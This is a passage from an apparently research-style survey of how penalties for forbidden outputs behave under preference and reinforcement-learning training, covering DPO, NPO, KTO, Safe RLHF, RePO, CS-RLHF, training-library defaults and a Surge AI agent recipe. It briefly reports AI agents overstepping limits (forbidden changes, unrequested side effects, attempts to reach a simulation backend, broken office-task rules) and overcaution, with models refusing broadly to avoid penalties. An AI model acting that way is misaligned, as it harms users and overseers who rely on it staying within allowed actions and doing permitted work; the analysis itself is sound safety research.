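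The wrong answers that did this damage were often nearly right, with one error or the wrong format, so penalizing every token also penalized reasoning that appeared in correct answers. But training without any penalties lowered average performance by 1.3%. Reducing the penalty on the shared tokens worked better, and improved results for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyzes agents that use a search tool and finds that penalizing a wrong answer lowers the probability of correct answers more when the model already assigned the wrong answer a low probability. If the same holds in safety training, each further penalty on a violation may lower the probability of acceptable responses more as the violation becomes rarer.

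### What a larger penalty would have done

In most pairs of the refusal test, both answers were refusals. Training didn't shrink a penalty for violations in these pairs, because neither answer was a violation. Training ten times as strongly on them would have pushed the model harder against refusing, and in pairs where both answers complied, it would have favored one violation over another more strongly. The experiment therefore shows that a comparison does not forbid the outputs it leaves out. The comparisons lost the distinction between permitted and forbidden outputs, rather than the size of a penalty.

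A stronger push could well have made things worse. In the two-weight example, an update twice as large would have raised the probability of the nerve-agent instructions to 75% instead of 28%. The harm from extra passes and from very large gaps suggests the same is true of real models. *DPO-Shift* (2025) proves that its method for weakening the push raises the preferred answer's probability but narrows the gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

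This evidence is indirect, since no one appears to have repeated the refusal test with pushes of different strengths. In the one-word experiments, multiplying the learning rate by five or halving it gave similar results. Wang and colleagues' study of negative learning got better results by varying the strength of the push during training, which suggests that the best strength changes as training proceeds.

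Training the model to favor the preferred response more strongly can help when that response is safe and the rejected one is a violation, as the offset did in Kim and colleagues' SafeDPO experiments.

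## Losses that mark a single output as bad

A preference comparison records only that nerve-agent instructions are worse than another answer. A developer with a collection of known violations can instead label each one as bad and train the model to make it less probable, without finding a better answer to pair it with. Because the examples are stored, the developer doesn't have to wait for the model to sample a rare violation, as with PPO and GRPO. If eight stored answers to the same prompt are all violations, training pushes down the probability of each one, whereas GRPO would give them all zero advantage if their rewards were equal.

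### Unlikelihood training and gradient ascent

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced the earliest of these losses to stop language models from repeating themselves. It adds a term −log(1 − p) for every unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. In the version that *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes, the unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared in the text. Ordinary training on the correct tokens continues alongside, so the full loss, as *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) gives it, is

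loss = −Σ log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(unwanted token))

with a weight α that developers choose for each task. To enforce a prohibition, they could put forbidden words in the second sum.

The gradient of −log(1 − p) is p/(1 − p) · ∇log p. With respect to the token's own logit (its score before the softmax), the gradient is p, so it is large for a likely token and almost zero for a rare one. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the loss by 0.104. Lowering it further to 0.000001 reduces the loss by only another 0.001, although the lower probability matters a great deal for a model that answers billions of queries.

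Gradient ascent on the usual prediction loss minimizes log π(y) for each bad output y. The gradient of log π(y) is the same as that of a policy gradient loss with a constant advantage of −1. Because log π(y) has no lower bound, training keeps pushing it down.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. In the 1% test, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth update and then deteriorated drastically. In the 5% test, the model's performance on everything else soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. They attribute the collapse to gradient ascent's constant push, which keeps moving the parameters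 after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer.

### A push that fades

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss without the winner:

loss = (2/β) log(1 + k^β), where k = π(y)/π_ref(y)

The gradient is ∇log π(y) multiplied by 2k^β/(1 + k^β). This weight is 1 at the start, when k = 1, and approaches zero as the output becomes less likely. With a very small β, the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

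On TOFU, forgetting counted as successful if a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never been trained on the fictional authors to be forgotten. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data passed this test while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With the weights on the two losses adjusted, the same combination could forget 90%. Up to a point, giving more weight to the ordinary training also improved the forgetting, perhaps because it kept the model's sentences coherent while NPO removed the facts.

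The successful models answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently and wrongly, but for a prohibition, such as one on nerve-agent instructions, developers usually want a refusal. NPO doesn't specify what the model should output instead. In their 2026 study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues took the final model's answers to held-out questions and checked whether updates earlier in training were already moving the model toward those answers. For two small Llama models on TOFU, the updates were doing so at every checkpoint. Training on bad examples alone can therefore move a model consistently toward particular answers, but those answers depend on the model, and nothing in the loss makes them safe.

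### Good and bad labels

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses good examples as well as bad ones, but no pairs. Its name comes from two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people weigh losses and gains differently, and it accordingly has separate weights for good and bad outputs. In the notation of *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss for a bad output is

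λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − log k))]

Here z₀ is a reference point and λ_U is the weight for undesirable outputs. The loss for a good output has the opposite sign inside the sigmoid and its own weight, λ_D. If we treat z₀ as a constant and write a for β(z₀ − log k), the gradient for a bad output is

λ_U · β · σ(a) · (1 − σ(a)) · ∇log π(y)

The push is strongest when log k equals z₀. Like NPO's, it weakens as a violation disappears, but it also weakens if the violation becomes much more common. With β = 1 and z₀ = 0, a violation that has become eight times as probable gets 40% of the initial push, compared with 178% under NPO.

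*KTO* (2024) learns only from a yes-or-no label, yet reports results as good as or better than those of preference-based methods. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, models trained with KTO did not successfully forget 5% or 10% of the authors. *Negating Negatives* (2024) introduces distributional dispreference optimization, which uses only negative examples from people. Zhang and colleagues describe its formulation as similar to NPO's.

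These losses differ most clearly when a violation is already rare. The table shows how many updates each loss takes to lower the probability of one bad output from 0.1 to one in a million. In this calculation, the trainer adjusts the output's score directly with a learning rate of 0.1. For KTO, z₀ is 0 and λ_U is set so that the first update is as large as in gradient ascent.

| Loss | Weight on ∇log π(y) | Updates needed |
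|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 120 |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | 4k^β/(1 + k^β)² | 130 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 2k^β/(1 + k^β) | 170 |
| KTO, β = 1 | as above | 250,000 |
| NPO, β = 1 | as above | 500,000 |
| Unlikelihood | p/(1 − p) | 10 million |

β matters far more than the choice between NPO and KTO. A small β lets the loss make a bad output much less likely, but brings back some of the risk of gradient ascent. For long texts, even with β = 0.1, the loss stops lowering the output's probability early, as in DPO.

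### Where the size could go

None of these losses contains P, but they have a multiplier, such as α or λ_U, outside the logarithm or sigmoid. The published versions use one value for all bad outputs, but a developer could use 1,000 for nerve-agent instructions and 10 for a curse. The first gradient against the instructions would then be 100 times as large, and no division by a standard deviation would cancel the difference. The multiplier is a better place for P than an offset inside the DPO loss, which can at most double the first gradient. Gradient clipping and Adam would still limit the effect, and a very large multiplier could make training as unstable as gradient ascent.

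These losses distinguish violations from clumsy answers only if developers reserve the bad label for violations. If the label comes from a thumbs-down button, it also covers clumsy answers, and a clumsy answer gets the same update as a violation whose probability has changed by the same factor.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

A cost model can apply an absolute label to new outputs, including violations that appear in no dataset. The annotators for *Safe RLHF* first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Let C_h be the cost of the more harmful answer in a pair and C_l that of the less harmful one. The cost model minimizes

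−log σ(C_h − C_l) − log σ(s_h C_h) − log σ(s_l C_l)

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it, as if each one were also compared with an imaginary answer on the borderline. Two sets of nerve-agent instructions now both get positive costs, whichever is worse.

In an ablation on the first-round data, a model trained on comparisons alone identified the more harmful answer 69.5% of the time but classified only 55.4% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Adding the sign terms raised these figures to 74.5% and 95.6%. In the two later rounds, classification accuracy with the sign terms was about 85%.

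The sign terms restore the distinction between harmful and safe answers, but not the degree of harm. Like the pairwise loss, each term saturates once the answer's cost is well on the correct side of zero. A curse and a nerve-agent recipe have the same label, so the sign term pushes both costs up equally. The comparisons can add gradations, but only between answers to the same prompt, and their loss also saturates because it uses a sigmoid.

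### From the cost to the policy

*Safe RLHF* then maximizes the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. It does this with a multiplier λ that changes during training:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

Here α is a learning rate. The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the model meets it. PPO computes separate advantages for reward and cost, A_R and A_C, and in effect trains on

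(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

within its usual limit on probability ratios. The division keeps the updates at a steady scale, but it also caps the weight of the cost at 1. Raising λ from 10 to 1,000 increases that weight from 0.91 to 0.999 and cuts the weight of the reward from 0.09 to 0.001. As with standardized sums, a larger multiplier eventually does little except remove helpfulness from the update.

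The meaningful zero also disappears at this stage. The cost advantage, A_C, measures how an answer's cost differs from what the value function predicted. Suppose the value function predicts a cost of 8 for a dangerous prompt and the model gives instructions with a cost of 5. A_C is about −3, so training reinforces the instructions as safer than expected. The zero affects the policy only indirectly, through λ. A GRPO trainer would have the same problem because it subtracts the group's mean cost, and it might also divide by the standard deviation.

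Even so, the whole procedure made a 7-billion-parameter model much safer. Human annotators found that the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.45% over three rounds, on evaluation prompts that included many designed to provoke such answers. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. The cost model and the multiplier can't account for all of the improvement, because each round also added new annotations, and the last two added prompts from researchers who had tried to break the model.

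### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

*Safe RLHF* initially aimed for every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so the paper limited the average cost instead. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another +5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint even though one of the two answers is unsafe.

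In the running example, seven emphatic refusals at −10 and one set of nerve-agent instructions at +5 average −8.1. The instructions' cost could rise to almost 70 before the average reached zero. A cost of 1,000 would violate the constraint despite the refusals, so preserving severity would prevent the refusals from offsetting the instructions. But the costs in *Safe RLHF*'s test data lay roughly between −20 and 20, and training with sigmoids does little to push costs much further.

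Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe answer counts as zero and can't offset an unsafe one. In the example, this raises the average to 0.63, above the limit. The multiplier grows with this average and never falls, although the trainer caps it.

Peng and colleagues couldn't apply the maximum to PPO's advantages, because a negative cost advantage doesn't mean an answer is safe. They instead split each batch into safe and unsafe answers by raw cost. They train the model only for helpfulness on the safe answers and use the combined objective, with the multiplier, on the unsafe ones.

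They compared RePO with *Safe RLHF* and with SACPO, a variant of DPO that trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other:

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.2 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| *Safe RLHF* | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.3 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
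| RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 7.5 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| *Safe RLHF* | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 4.1 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The *Safe RLHF* rows show compensation in practice. The Llama model's average cost was well below zero, yet the same cost model rated 23% of its answers unsafe. RePO produced more safe answers without lowering the helpfulness score. GPT-4's judgements, made on different prompts, are much less favorable overall but also rank RePO higher. They deserve more weight than the cost model's, since the cost model also supplied the training signal.

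RePO doesn't solve the problem of prompts that always lead to a violation. Once the value function predicts the cost, the helpfulness term, weighted by 1/(1 + λ), still favors the most helpful violation. The cap on the multiplier also limits the weight given to a violation.

### A classifier as the cost model

CS-RLHF, a method by Pandit and colleagues, doesn't use comparisons. They trained a classifier on 2,500 prompts and answers labeled safe or unsafe, and use its estimated probability of "unsafe" as the cost. Any content that could assist malicious use counts as unsafe, whatever the user's stated purpose. Because the cost always lies between 0 and 1, CS-RLHF discards severity more completely than *Safe RLHF* does. A curse and a nerve-agent recipe both score about 1 if the classifier is confident that they are unsafe. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that binary labels can't represent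 degrees of harm.

The bounded cost reduces compensation because no answer can score far below zero, but some compensation remains because the penalty in CS-RLHF still depends on the average cost of a batch. With a threshold of 0.5, a batch in which 40% of answers scored 1 and the rest scored 0 would get no penalty. Pandit and colleagues chose the average, arguing that a constraint on every answer would make optimization brittle. RePO's results suggest that penalizing answers individually can work, at least when the penalty is soft.

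The experiment was designed to separate the effects of the classifier and the new penalty by training four policies and testing them on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. WildGuard is an independent safety classifier.

| Cost model | Policy objective | Safe, human judges | Safe and helpful, human judges | Safe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | *Safe RLHF* | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
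| *Safe RLHF* | CS-RLHF | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | *Safe RLHF* | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Both changes helped, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. This result conflicts with *Safe RLHF*, which also tried a safety classifier as its cost signal and found it much less effective at reducing harm than its own cost model. The training data may explain the difference. Pandit and colleagues wrote many of their examples by hand, including 200 prompts in the style of JailbreakBench, so their classifier was well prepared for this test.

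### Penalties on harmless answers

A loss that marks single outputs as bad does harm when the label is wrong or when its effect spreads to other outputs. Gradient ascent makes models less fluent. Milder methods can make them less willing to answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to say "I don't know" about authors they were meant to forget, the models began to say it in reply to common-sense questions too. RePO has separate scale factors for reward and cost, partly to keep the model from writing meaningless text that scores well on both.

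Pandit and colleagues report a much larger problem with *Safe RLHF*'s cost model. On 1,000 labeled answers from that project's own test data, it flagged all 534 unsafe answers as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Even a plain refusal to explain how to steal government data got a positive cost. They blame the comparisons between answers. K answers to a prompt give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, so the pressure to give one safe answer a higher cost than another could push that cost above zero. In their example, this happens with five answers.

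That explanation doesn't fit the published loss, which has a label term for each answer in every comparison, so the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. If we redo the example with equal numbers, the safe answer settles at −0.45 instead of +0.1. The 422 false alarms are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 85% or more that *Safe RLHF* measured. A difference in scale or threshold may be responsible. The examples Pandit and colleagues print have *Safe RLHF* costs between 0.68 and 0.84, far narrower than the original range, and a uniform upward shift would produce this pattern of errors.

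A classifier trained on the *Safe RLHF* training data flagged 22 of 466 safe answers and missed 8 of 534 unsafe ones. These error rates are low, but false alarms make up a larger share of flagged answers as violations become rarer. If 1% of a model's answers are violations and the error rates stay the same, about 83% of the flagged answers are harmless. With a penalty of P = 1,000 for each flagged answer, harmless answers would lose 47 points on average, much more than ordinary differences in helpfulness change the reward. The model could avoid this penalty by refusing to discuss any subject that tends to trigger the classifier. A large penalty therefore requires much more accurate labels than a small one.

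Developers can also use the costs to choose between finished answers, without changing the model. Pandit and colleagues generate ten answers and return the one with the highest value of

reward − λ · max(cost − threshold, 0)

The penalty applies to each answer separately, and nothing standardizes or clips it before the choice. If at least one candidate is safe, a large enough λ provably keeps the chosen answer's cost within any desired distance of the threshold. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the answers chosen this way to be safe, compared with 49 for *Safe RLHF*. If all ten candidates are violations, the method still returns one of them.

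## What training software and published recipes do with penalties

Most developers train with an existing library, so its default settings determine what happens to their penalty. TRL comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and NeMo RL comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. OpenRLHF is an independent open-source project. In late 2026, their documentation gives these settings:

| Library | Division by a standard deviation | Limit on raw rewards | Limit on advantages |
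|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Yes, within each group of 8 | None | None |
| OpenRLHF | Yes, unless the developer's choice of method or settings removes it | −10 to 10 | None |
| NeMo RL | Yes, within each group of 16 | Off; 0 to 1 if switched on | Off; −5 to 5 given as an example |

### TRL

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes three ways to scale rewards. All three subtract the group mean. The default then divides by the group's standard deviation, the second option divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and the third doesn't divide at all. The default group has eight completions, as in the running example, so if a developer adds a penalty function and changes nothing else, a lone violation has an advantage of at most 2.65 in size, whether the function returns −10 or −1,000.

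If there are several reward functions, the trainer adds their outputs before normalizing them, so a large penalty can leave helpfulness with little influence. One setting switches to GDPO's order, which normalizes the rewards separately before adding them.

TRL's logs can mislead developers about a penalty's strength because they record each reward function's average output before scaling. In a batch of 512 completions, one violation at −1,000 lowers the logged average by almost 2 points and one at −10 lowers it by 0.02, but after scaling both can produce nearly the same update. TRL also logs the share of completions whose group had no variation in reward. A high share means that many groups produce no signal, but developers can't tell from it whether those groups consisted of refusals or violations.

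Hugging Face warns that without the division, the size of the updates depends on the raw reward scale. Even without it, the trainer limits the gradient norm to 1.0 by default, so a penalty of 1,000 would mostly shrink what the model learns from the rest of the batch. Two other limits are inactive by default. The KL coefficient is zero, so nothing pulls the probability of a suppressed violation back toward its reference value, and the trainer makes one update per batch, so PPO's limit on probability ratios has no effect.

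### OpenRLHF

According to OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, the choice of algorithm largely determines the normalization. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and its variant Dr. GRPO skips that step. A separate setting turns off division by the standard deviation of the advantages. Developers can also normalize raw rewards with a running mean and standard deviation.

By default, the trainer clips raw rewards to between −10 and 10 with every algorithm, so a penalty of 1,000 becomes 10.

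How much this matters depends on what the penalty is for. OpenRLHF's default KL coefficient is 0.01, so at the exact optimum even a penalty of 10 divides the odds of a violation by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Raising the limit would therefore make no practical difference unless the penalty competes with other rewards, as in the earlier example of a more forthcoming style of answering.

A custom reward function in OpenRLHF returns a reward, which determines the advantage, and a separate score, which the trainer uses to filter out unwanted samples. This separation is useful for prohibitions because developers can filter by a violation label even if the reward also includes a formatting bonus. For example, it would help them discard a group of eight responses that all give nerve-agent instructions and differ only in formatting.

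OpenRLHF has an option that replaces the whole reward for a truncated answer with a fixed negative number, such as −0.5. The replacement happens before normalization, so normalization and later steps can still change the size of the penalty. For training on comparisons, OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists switches for a margin loss in reward models, IPO, and an added imitation loss in DPO. Developers have to turn these on themselves.

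### NeMo RL

NeMo RL's optional reward scaling can erase a penalty. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, it clips each reward to a source range, then maps that range to a target range. Both ranges run from 0 to 1 by default, so if developers turn scaling on without changing them, every negative reward becomes 0. In the running example, the violation at −1,000 then has the same reward as the seven harmless answers at 0, and the group produces no update. If the harmless answers earn 1, the violation still ranks below them, but no lower than a harmless failure.

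The library also has penalties, off by default, that set the reward to zero when an answer is empty, repeats its reasoning or contains a token from a developer's list of unwanted tokens. The token list is the closest to a ban on certain words, but a reward of zero penalizes a banned word more than an ordinary failure only if ordinary failures earn more than zero.

NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* recommends clipping normalized advantages when small differences in reward make them extreme, and gives −5 and 5 as example limits. These limits would have no effect in a group of 16 with ordinary standardization, where no advantage can exceed about 4. They can have an effect when the trainer standardizes over more rewards. NeMo RL's default batch has 512 completions, 16 for each of 32 prompts. If the trainer standardized the whole batch, a lone violation would have an advantage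 of −22.6, which clipping would reduce to −5. Any kind of violation rarer than one in 26 would get the same −5, so clipping removes the extra weight that batch standardization gives to rare violations.

NVIDIA's settings for each training stage of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* include an advantage clip. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL* describes another configuration, which combines group and batch normalization and skips groups whose rewards are all the same.

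NeMo RL also supports GDPO. It always runs the final standardization over the batch, even if developers turn off normalization for the separate rewards. It also assigns the listed weights to the rewards in alphabetical order by reward name, so a developer who lists the weights in another order could accidentally apply the safety weight to the brevity reward. The standard logs record only the total reward, so they might not reveal the mistake.

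### Overwriting the advantage

NeMo RL has one option that takes a penalty around standardization altogether. NVIDIA provides it for invalid tool calls and for malformed reasoning, such as a reasoning section that the model never closes. It works in four steps:

1. The trainer computes normalized advantages as usual.
2. A detector flags each message that contains the fault.
3. The trainer replaces the advantage of every token in that message with a fixed negative number, −c.
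4. All other messages keep their ordinary advantages.

Both options are off until developers set c. In an agent's long record of actions, the replacement affects only the faulty message. Plain GRPO would also apply the penalty for one bad tool call to every correct call in the same attempt.

The same mechanism could enforce a prohibition, if developers had a detector for violations. Let p be the total probability of violations for a prompt. If every sampled violation has an advantage of −c, violations contribute this to the expected gradient:

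Σ π(y) · (−c) · ∇log π(y) = −c∇p

where the sum runs over the violations. A raw penalty of size c contributes exactly the same term to the plain policy gradient. The overwrite thus restores the penalty's absolute size, while ordinary advantages stay on their standardized scale.

The overwrite also solves the problem of groups in which every completion is a violation. All eight sets of nerve-agent instructions would get −c, including the one with a formatting bonus, because the overwrite discards the other rewards. Subtracting the penalty from the normalized advantage, as Li and colleagues did for invalid tool calls in *RoboHarness-RL*, would keep the bonus. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that bonus into an advantage of +2.65, so any deduction smaller than 2.65 would leave the violation that earned it with a positive advantage.

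Replacing the advantage with −c can also weaken a penalty. With c = 1, a lone violation that would have had an advantage of −2.65 gets only −1. A c of 1,000 would run into the limit on the gradient norm and could damage the rest of the model's training. Developers also need a reliable detector, since a false alarm gives a good message an advantage of −c. Invalid tool calls suit the method well because a program can check them exactly, whereas nerve-agent instructions are much harder to define.

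### Surge AI's recipe

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, November 2026) gives an unusually complete account of a recipe with explicit prohibitions. Mehta and Chen, who work at Surge AI, a company that builds training datasets, trained NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super separately on each of five datasets. Each run produced an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes the model's behavior.

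The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It uses CISPO without a KL term, limits the gradient norm to 1.0, and drops groups whose attempts all earn the same reward.

One dataset places the model in a simulated company with mail, calendars, tickets and files. Each task has a list of requirements and a list of things that must not change. The reward is normally the share of requirements met, with a deduction for forbidden content. It falls sharply if the model changes something it should have left alone, causes a side effect nobody asked for, or tries to reach the simulation's backend:

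| Requirements met | No rule broken | Forbidden change or side effect | Attempt to reach the backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Half | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| All | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The penalties are small, but they rank the outcomes sensibly. An attempt that meets every requirement but makes a forbidden change earns no more than one that accomplishes nothing and does no harm. Most of the penalty comes from withholding credit for the task, as with the conditional rewards that worked well with GDPO.

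Without division, these differences reach the optimizer at their original size. If eight attempts meet every requirement but one of them makes a forbidden change, its advantage is −0.875 and each of the others gets +0.125, as in the running example with P = 1. If that attempt had tried to reach the backend instead, its advantage would be −1.09.

If all eight attempts make a forbidden change and only one meets the requirements, that one has an advantage of +0.22. Training still reinforces that violation, but much less than with standardization, which would give it +2.65. The flat −0.25 for backend attempts avoids the problem, because eight such attempts earn the same reward and the trainer drops the group.

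These penalties are too small to act as absolute prohibitions, and their size affects which strategy training favors in this recipe. A careless strategy that meets every requirement but makes a forbidden change 40% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6. A careful strategy that never breaks a rule but meets only half the requirements earns 0.5, so training favors the careless one. If a forbidden change earned a fixed reward of −1 instead, the careless strategy would average 0.2 and training would favor the careful one.

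Mehta and Chen also adjust some advantages after subtracting the mean. If the model runs out of space in the middle of a turn, that turn's advantage A becomes min(A, 0) − 0.1. If the model ignores a notice to wrap up, A becomes min(A, 0) − 0.2. The formula removes any positive advantage and subtracts a little more, so training can never reinforce the fault. Unlike NeMo RL's overwrite, it also can't weaken an advantage that was already strongly negative. The recipe uses the formula only for faults of length and persistence, but with a larger constant it might also work for violations.

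### What happened to rule-breaking

Mehta and Chen compared two adapters on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks with their own rules. The tool-use adapter was trained on the simulated company. The document adapter was trained to answer questions about PDF files, and its reward contained no prohibitions on actions.

| Adapter | Tasks passed, before and after | Tasks with a broken rule, before and after | Change in rule-breaking, 95% interval |
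|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 14.8% to 27.5% | 37.3% to 32.5% | −8.5 to −1.2 points |
| Documents | 13.5% to 21.5% | 34.7% to 40.0% | +1.7 to +9.0 points |

The starting figures differ because the two adapters ran on different deployments of the base model. Both adapters made the model more capable, but only the one trained with penalties for breaking rules made it break fewer rules. This suggests that penalties in the reward can matter even when they are small.

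Mehta and Chen used one set of penalties throughout and never ran the recipe with standardization, so their results don't show whether a larger penalty would have worked better. The two adapters also differed in their tasks, tools and rewards, any of which could explain the gap between them.

The base model probably broke many rules because it had not read them. In one task, a message in the inbox set a minimum balance for sending statements to clients. The base model never opened the inbox and sent a statement to a client whose balance was below the minimum. With the tool-use adapter, the model read the message and followed the rule. Across all tasks, the base model opened neither the inbox nor the messaging service Slack 74.3% of the time, compared with 41.2% with the adapter. The penalty may have taught the model to look for rules, but making it ten times as large would not help a model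 that could not work out where to look.

Reading more can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the document adapter also opened the inbox or Slack more often and still broke more rules. It may have had more opportunities to break them, since a model that gives up early changes little. Even with the tool-use adapter, the model broke a rule in about a third of tasks, which is far too often for a true prohibition.

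Another hint comes from the adapter for instructions with many constraints, whose reward combines the share of criteria met with a bonus for meeting all of them. Breaking a prohibition therefore lowers the reward as much as missing any other criterion. On a related benchmark, the adapter's success rate rose by 17.9 points for implicit requirements but only 2.3 points for prohibitions. There were only 22 prohibition tasks, and the interval for that gain runs from −6.3 to +11.4, so the difference could easily be chance.

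### How laboratories combine safety and helpfulness

Large laboratories may train for different goals at different times instead of adding a safety penalty to a helpfulness reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning: tasks with checkable answers, then software engineering, then RLHF. Training in stages avoids the need for a coefficient to balance these goals within one reward, but a later stage can weaken what the model learned in an earlier one.

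Another approach is to train separate models and combine them afterwards. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained specialized teacher models for areas such as chat, coding and agentic safety, and used them to train the final model. A penalty in the safety teacher's training affects the final model only through the teacher's behavior. If P = 10 and P = 1,000 produced the same teacher, the choice between them would not affect the final model.

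*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives more detail about the reward for a teacher trained mainly with RLHF. A reward model compares each response with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B, and scores it on several criteria. The reward is the mean of those scores, minus a small penalty for long reasoning. A plain mean is a poor way to express a prohibition. If safety were one of ten criteria scored from 0 to 1, the most dangerous answer would lose 0.1 for being unsafe, the same amount an answer would lose for failing completely on style.

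OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is, so the safety score works as a gate and the reward is never negative. The gate in the earlier example gave refusals the same zero as violations. OpenAI's version can avoid this tie because a refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative counts as somewhat helpful.

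In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek calculates the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation as its original GRPO did. This preserves the size of a penalty. But as Hugging Face describes the method, the trainer also ignores completions with negative advantages if the policy has moved too far from the one that generated them, which discards their penalties altogether. TRL offers this filter as an option.

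None of these recipes is known to use a very large penalty. The largest penalty in Surge AI's tool-use reward puts an attempt 1.25 points below full success, and the rewards for two answers under OpenAI's product can differ by at most 1. Developers may have found that large penalties do nothing after standardization or destabilize training without it. Or they may never have tried them, since most published recipes aim to make models more capable and treat safety briefly.

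Frontier laboratories publish little about the scale of their rewards, so one of them could use a penalty of 1,000 without outsiders knowing. Even if a laboratory disclosed that number, we could not calculate its effect without knowing how the trainer normalizes and clips rewards and how often the model produces violations during training.
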